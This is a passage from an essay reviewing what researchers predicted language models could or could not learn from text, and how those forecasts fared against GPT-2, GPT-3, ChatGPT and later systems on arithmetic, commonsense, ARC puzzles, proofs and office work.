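Human feedback might create new concepts, select among those formed in pretraining, or change how a model expresses them. There is little evidence that it creates many. Base models from several families already organise everyday words much as people do, and a preference between two answers carries too little information to teach a model what a banjo is. If feedback does create concepts, they are most likely about the conversation itself, such as what counts as a helpful answer or a request to refuse.

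There is stronger evidence that later training changes how well models express the information they encode. In Laubrock's true-or-false task, the base models gave wrong answers even where probes could read the correct ones from their internal states, and later training corrected those answers. Tuning can also make expression worse, as it did on average in Laubrock's task with German texts and apparently in Chlapanis and colleagues' property lists.

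Tuning changed the internal states of the Qwen and Minitron models, so it affected more than expression. This change could be selection, but we cannot tell from the similarity scores whether it is the kind Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. Their account requires that training keep a state because it carries correct information, and a state can become more human-like just because raters prefer familiar wording.

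Models with public checkpoints make a more direct test possible. Researchers could look in a base model for one state that tracks which mushrooms are poisonous and another that tracks which ones people believe are poisonous. They could then change each state after every stage of training to find out which one controls the model's answers. If feedback gives models the function of getting the facts right, the state that tracks actual toxicity should come to affect the answers more than the one that tracks opinion, even for species that most people are wrong about. If the state that tracks opinion gains influence instead, feedback has taught the model what raters think.

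## What researchers expected of scaling and what happened

Researchers have often predicted what language models would never learn from text, or what a larger model would soon do. Most of these predictions concern *scaling*, which means increasing a model's size, training data and computation. They are useful evidence because researchers could not fit their theories to results they had not yet seen. But when a model does something that someone had called impossible, either the model has what the task was thought to require, or the task never required it.

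Beating the best human chess players turned out not to require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

### A bear, a sum and a translation

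In December 2019, Bender and Koller typed a plea for help with a bear into an online demonstration of GPT-2. The output began, "You're not going to get away with this!" They gave a 774-million-parameter version a better chance by starting a story in which a survivalist is about to give advice, and they printed the first five continuations without choosing among them. In one, the advice was to punch the bear and run to the store. In another, it was to strap sticks to the chest before running away. Bender and Koller concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities go with bears and sticks, but could not connect the words to anything.

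Bender and Koller also had the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". Its answers included seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation turned into a story without giving a number. They wrote that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". They used "pure LM" to mean a model trained only to predict text.

That forecast failed before they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI had published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. It had more than 200 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 that failed at the sum, and it was also trained only to predict text. After a few examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions, about 25 percent of four-digit ones and 9 percent of five-digit ones.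 GPT-3 could certainly add three and five, but it had probably not learned a general method, because a child who understands carrying would not get so much worse with each extra digit.

*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) suggested that an octopus trained on text might well say something reasonably creative about fighting a bear with sticks. It argued that text is enough to learn how things relate to one another, though not to recognise a bear or move a stick. Bender and Koller also held that the octopus could not recognise a bear on sight, but they thought it would need to in order to give advice. By 2023, Søgaard was getting decent advice from language models, so the 2021 paper was right on that point.

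Bender and Koller also conceded that if a model learned to translate accurately without matched examples from the two languages, this would seem to contradict their argument. Large language models now translate well even when their developers don't deliberately supply matched examples, but the web text they train on happens to contain many translations. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, found more than 30 million translated pairs, covering at least 44 languages, in the training text of Google's PaLM. When they trained smaller models without such pairs, translation got worse. The success of these models therefore does not meet Bender and Koller's condition.

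### Grape juice and bathing suits

In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published tests of GPT-3 in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran the questions. In one test, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer finds his suit stained but has a clean, stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 continued the story by having him wear it to court.

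Marcus and Davis attributed the first answer to phrases that often occur together, since mentions of death often follow sentences in which somebody cannot smell a drink but swallows it anyway. They thought GPT-3 had learned correlations between words and nothing about juice. They also concluded that a hundredfold increase in data had helped only a bit, and that while more data made for more fluent language, "it does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

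They reported one result that complicates their explanation. When they presented the same story as a quiz about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe mixture". They replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work, which is a fair complaint about a product but a weaker argument about concepts. GPT-3 was a base model, trained to continue a text plausibly, and a story that dwells on a drink the hero cannot smell reads like the start of a murder mystery. The model may have had the information that grape juice is harmless and still produced "You are now dead" because it suited the genre. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on LessWrong, made use of this by prompting GPT-3 with a conversation in which the physicist Stephen Hawking answers even silly questions clearly and correctly. GPT-3 then did well on questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2.

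Two years later there was a rematch. The blogger Scott Alexander took six of the published prompts that GPT-3 had failed and ran them through the current version, which answered four correctly, one questionably and one wrongly. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that anyone who retests only old failures can find improvement but never deterioration. They reran their whole set of about 80 examples:

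| Year | Tests | Success | Failure | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The objection was good. In 2020 GPT-3 gave the correct answer, seven, when asked how many frogs are on a log if it starts with six, two leave and three join, but in 2022 its answer was five.

However, the small overall gain shows less than it seems to. With only 80 questions, chance can easily move a score by five or six points. Davis and Marcus designed the questions to be hard and dropped those that a game powered by GPT-3 answered sensibly, so the percentages do not measure how often GPT-3 was right in general. The marking also required judgement. One answer advised asking the waiter for a spoon but failed because it then suggested eating the soup with a fork instead, while a story in which a teaspoon of lubricant made juice "extremely sweet and syrupy"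 passed. The rerun also did not isolate the effect of scaling, because OpenAI had meanwhile trained the model further on computer code and on answers written by people.

Another weakness of published questions is that when a model's answers to them improve, an outsider who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the developer patched those questions or the model improved through broader training. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes a trick question about a supposed link between Donald Trump's tweets and distant economic events. GPT-3 had once responded with fantasies about corn, krill and North Korean phone users, but by March 2022 it answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The title suggests that OpenAI had patched the embarrassing answers, though training on human preferences could have had the same effect without anyone targeting that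 question.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, handled most questions of this kind easily, and researchers no longer test leading models with questions like the one about grape juice. But Davis and Marcus's complaint about reliability still applies. Beger and colleagues, testing GPT-5.4 on coloured grids, found that a model can still pass a demanding set of tests in one run and fail it in the next.

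### The object on the table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known forecast of this kind on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. His example was that an object on a table moves when you push the table. LeCun thought this so obvious that nobody would write it down: "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, even if it were "GPT 5000". He called learning common sense from text basically hopeless and compared it with earlier attempts to write down all the facts that people know. He expected machines to learn such things from video.

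ChatGPT, released that November, could answer the question. Its pretraining text mostly ended in September 2021, before the interview, so it had not simply read LeCun's example in that text. As far as outsiders know, the model behind it was also trained on text alone.

A learner can pick up rules that nobody states. LeCun was wrong to assume otherwise, though he may have been right that hardly anyone states this one. In a novel, a waiter might wheel in a trolley and then pour tea from the pot. Nobody explains that the pot came in on the trolley, but the sentence only makes sense if it did, and a model that has learned that things on a trolley move with it will predict such sentences better. Piantadosi and Hill's astronomer similarly works out gravity from the path of the moon.

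LeCun's example failed, but one well-chosen question cannot test his broader claim that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world. In 2026, Chlapanis and colleagues found that models were poor at rating how people use their bodies, which fits his claim better than the table example does.

In March 2023 the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a related forecast in the *New York Times*, writing that the correct explanations of language "cannot be learned just by marinating in big data". *For the First Time, AI Analyzes Language as Well as a Human Expert* (Nadis, 2025) describes a challenge to this claim by the linguists Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes. They gave several models linguists' tasks, such as diagramming sentences with nested clauses and finding the sound rules of small invented languages. OpenAI's o1 did much better than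 the others. Because the invented languages were new, it could not have memorised their analyses. But OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, so its success does not show that big data was enough.

Some critics still count a model's failure to draw a correct diagram as proof that it lacks the principles of language. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) replies that his five-year-old uses language very well and cannot draw one either. The critics make Hofstadter's mistake about chess in reverse, by assuming that using language requires a skill that people who use it often lack.

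In June 2022 Hofstadter described in *The Economist* how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as what the record was for walking across the English Channel. GPT-3 gave a time, and Hofstadter concluded that there were no concepts behind its answers. A year later he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that the progress of these systems had shaken beliefs he had held for decades. He had thought that machines able to rival human thought were very far off, and that thinking required loops in which a system's activity feeds back on itself. In a language model, signals travel in one direction to produce each word, and he had not expected such a design to do so much.

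Hofstadter had changed his mind only in part. Weeks later, in *The Atlantic*, he criticised GPT-4's attempt to write an essay in his voice as hollow and unlike him. His change of mind is not an experiment and cannot establish that language models have concepts, but it shows that the detailed theory of concepts he had worked out over forty years had led him to expect much less from the models.

### What the surveys found

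The debate's most quoted forecasters may not have been typical. In May and June 2022, between LeCun's interview and the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked language researchers whether they agreed with a list of claims and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree. The results, published in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified.

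| Claim | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Some model with access to images, actions and so on could do so | 67% | – |
| Tests that use only text can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

The researchers knew they were divided over text-only models, but they greatly overestimated their colleagues' confidence in scaling, which was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual views. Half thought that practical success on some important problem would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, which current models do not use.

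Michael and colleagues left "understanding" undefined in their question because they did not want to build an answer into it. Two people who agreed on every fact about a model could therefore answer differently. The claim also concerned what "some" model could do with enough data and computation, so someone could agree with it while thinking that GPT-3 understood nothing. Only 31 percent of researchers in Europe agreed, compared with 61 percent in the United States. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but about 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association, so the overall figure of 51 percent is probably too high for the field.

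Nobody seems to have repeated the question since. The closest survey is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 percent of 303 researchers from several fields regarded current systems as intelligent. This survey asked about intelligence instead of understanding, and about existing systems instead of any that someone might build, so the drop from the earlier 51 percent does not mean that researchers had become more sceptical.

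### Why abilities can seem to appear suddenly

Researchers who forecast failure often reasoned from a score near zero, for example that a larger GPT-2 could not add because GPT-2 could not. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks for which this reasoning failed. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Arithmetic was one of their examples. The second-largest version of GPT-3, with 13 billion parameters, got only about half of two-digit sums right and did very badly on longer ones.

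Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

p¹⁰

The table follows six imaginary models, each a little better than the one before.

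| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 10 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 of 10 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 of 10 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 of 10 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 of 10 | 90.4% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column hardly changes for the first three models and then rises sharply. On a test of 200 questions, the first model would most likely score zero, so a researcher who looked only at complete answers would see no sign that it was learning.

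Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the supposed emergent abilities on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scores that give no credit for near misses. When they counted how many corrections GPT-3's sums needed, its progress looked smooth. They also made abilities "emerge" in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

Their explanation does not cover every case. GPT-3 got about 80 percent of three-digit sums right. If its errors on each digit were independent, that would mean it got each digit right about 93 percent of the time, and it should have got about 69 percent of five-digit sums right, but it got 9 percent. Each digit must therefore have been harder to get right in longer sums, perhaps because a mistake in carrying spoils the digits that follow. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the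 Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) also reports tasks on which models stayed at chance until they reached a certain level of skill at predicting text, even when the scoring allowed for partial success.

In practice, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, since a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong. But that score is a poor guide to how the next model will perform, and a sudden rise in it is not evidence that a model suddenly acquired a concept.

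Forecasters who relied on trends were also wrong. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several tests. They expected the best model of June 2022 to score about 13 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but Google's Minerva scored 50 percent. Minerva was a language model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, still by predicting text, so its score is evidence that models can learn more from text than the forecasters expected.

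### Optimists' deadlines

Optimists have often predicted AI milestones too early. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. In July 2020 Elon Musk told the *New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, but by July 2025 it clearly was not.

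Alexander made a more careful forecast in June 2022, during the same argument about scaling that had led him to retest GPT-3. He bet a reader that image generators would master complicated descriptions by June 2025. One of the five descriptions was a stained-glass window showing a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's beak. The generators of 2022 produced all these things but put the key in the wrong place. Alexander declared victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers disputed the pictures, and won in 2025 with an image generator built into GPT-4o.

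That bet concerned which object stands in which relation to another, something critics said statistics could not capture. He won by the deadline. But he had bet on increased size, and the winning system also differed in design from the ones that had failed.

### Puzzles and proofs

Chollet built his grid puzzles, ARC, because he thought ordinary benchmarks rewarded memory. He argued in 2024 that larger language models would not solve them because they mostly retrieve stored patterns. GPT-3 had solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and after four years of scaling, GPT-4o solved about 5 percent. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent. OpenAI had trained it by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Chollet was therefore roughly right about larger models trained in the old way, but once the training changed, models began solving the puzzles within months.

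Newer versions of the test lasted an even shorter time. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder grids, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goal the player must discover without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
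| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | March 2026 | Leading models | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

The o3 figure comes from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the November 2026 results come from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Its predecessor had reached 99.9 percent in the same way, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports near the top of the announcement. According to the software company MindStudio, the adapter lets the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, as it would in a finished product. That seems a reasonable way to test a product, but it makes comparison with older models unfair, and the 30-point difference between the two setups shows how much of a score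 can depend on things other than the model. The test's organisers called the result a real step forward in interactive reasoning but warned against taking it as proof of general intelligence.

Progress in mathematics has been greater still. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. In September 2026 the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which a foundation had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, *Live Science* reported. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also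 found with AI, followed in November.

The models could not have copied these proofs from their training text, because the proofs did not yet exist. The proofs therefore contradict the strongest version of the parrot claim, that models only recombine what people have already written, unless "recombine" also covers what mathematicians do. They are weaker evidence about whether the word "coconut" refers to anything when a model uses it, because mathematical objects have no smell or colour, and a proof checker can reward a correct step without any contact with the physical world. On a view like Harnad's, a system without senses should do best at mathematics.

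### Ordinary work

If models that score high on puzzles and proofs also had the abilities that accompany such scores in people, they should be able to do office work easily. Some users think they can. The engineers' newsletter Latent Space tested GPT-6 Astra on a great deal of practical work before the model's release and placed it among a new class of fully capable AI engineers.

In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave a less optimistic assessment in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Its staff gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a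 data centre.

The kinds of mistake the models made are more informative than the averages. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Someone who understands a research question can usually tell an important result from a trivial one, so these failures are more direct evidence about understanding than an arithmetic error would be.

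Still, one organisation's tasks are a small sample, and its own employees set the standard. Those employees have background that no prompt fully supplies, so a new recruit with the same instructions might also fall short. The finding that two models can tie on benchmarks but differ by 17 points on real work is harder to dismiss. It supports Chen and colleagues' warning that a measure becomes worse evidence once developers optimise for it.

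Scaling has also left some gaps almost untouched, such as the one between the properties that models and people list for a word.

### Which training deserves the credit

GPT-3's sums, ChatGPT's answer about the table and Minerva's mathematics refute specific claims about what models cannot learn from text, because these early systems had learned mostly or entirely from text. The results of 2026 come from systems that also learned from images, used tools and received rewards for answers that a program could check. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* points out that during reinforcement learning, models try sequences of actions that never appeared in their pretraining text. When such a system proves a theorem, we cannot tell how far training on prediction alone would have taken it.

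Lupyan notes that the public largely ignored GPT-3 and was astonished by ChatGPT, although most of the knowledge was already in GPT-3. In his preliminary tests, base models could write an implausible sentence such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to write a grammatical sentence with no meaning. Tuning on a small set of ordinary requests was enough to bring out this ability, even though none of the requests asked for a judgement about grammar. This looks more like a change in what the models can do on request than a new understanding of English, but the tests were informal.

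Bender and Koller said that their argument about models trained only on form did not apply to models trained on reading-comprehension questions or on sentence pairs marked for entailment, because such data also contain information about meaning. Instruction tuning and human feedback plausibly provide such information too. A defender of their argument can therefore accept everything that today's assistants do and reply that none of them was trained on form alone.

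*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) goes further and interprets their definition of meaning as ruling out understanding in a text-only system, whatever the system says. A sceptic who relies on this definition, or on any other that makes meaning depend on where a system's words came from, has not made a prediction that a test score could refute. This is not a flaw in the definition, but it means the sceptic cannot count GPT-2's advice about the bear as evidence either, because good advice would not have changed the sceptic's conclusion.

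Besides their argument from definition, Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus's use of language would "eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words are about. They argued that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This is a claim about behaviour, and the evidence is against its reasoning. The models in Zimmerman and colleagues' work followed the rules of newly invented languages, so they were not looking up stored replies. The prediction has no date, so no finite record can refute it. A sceptic could make it testable by specifying, before the next model appears, a conversation in which that model's replies will differ from those of someone who understands the words.
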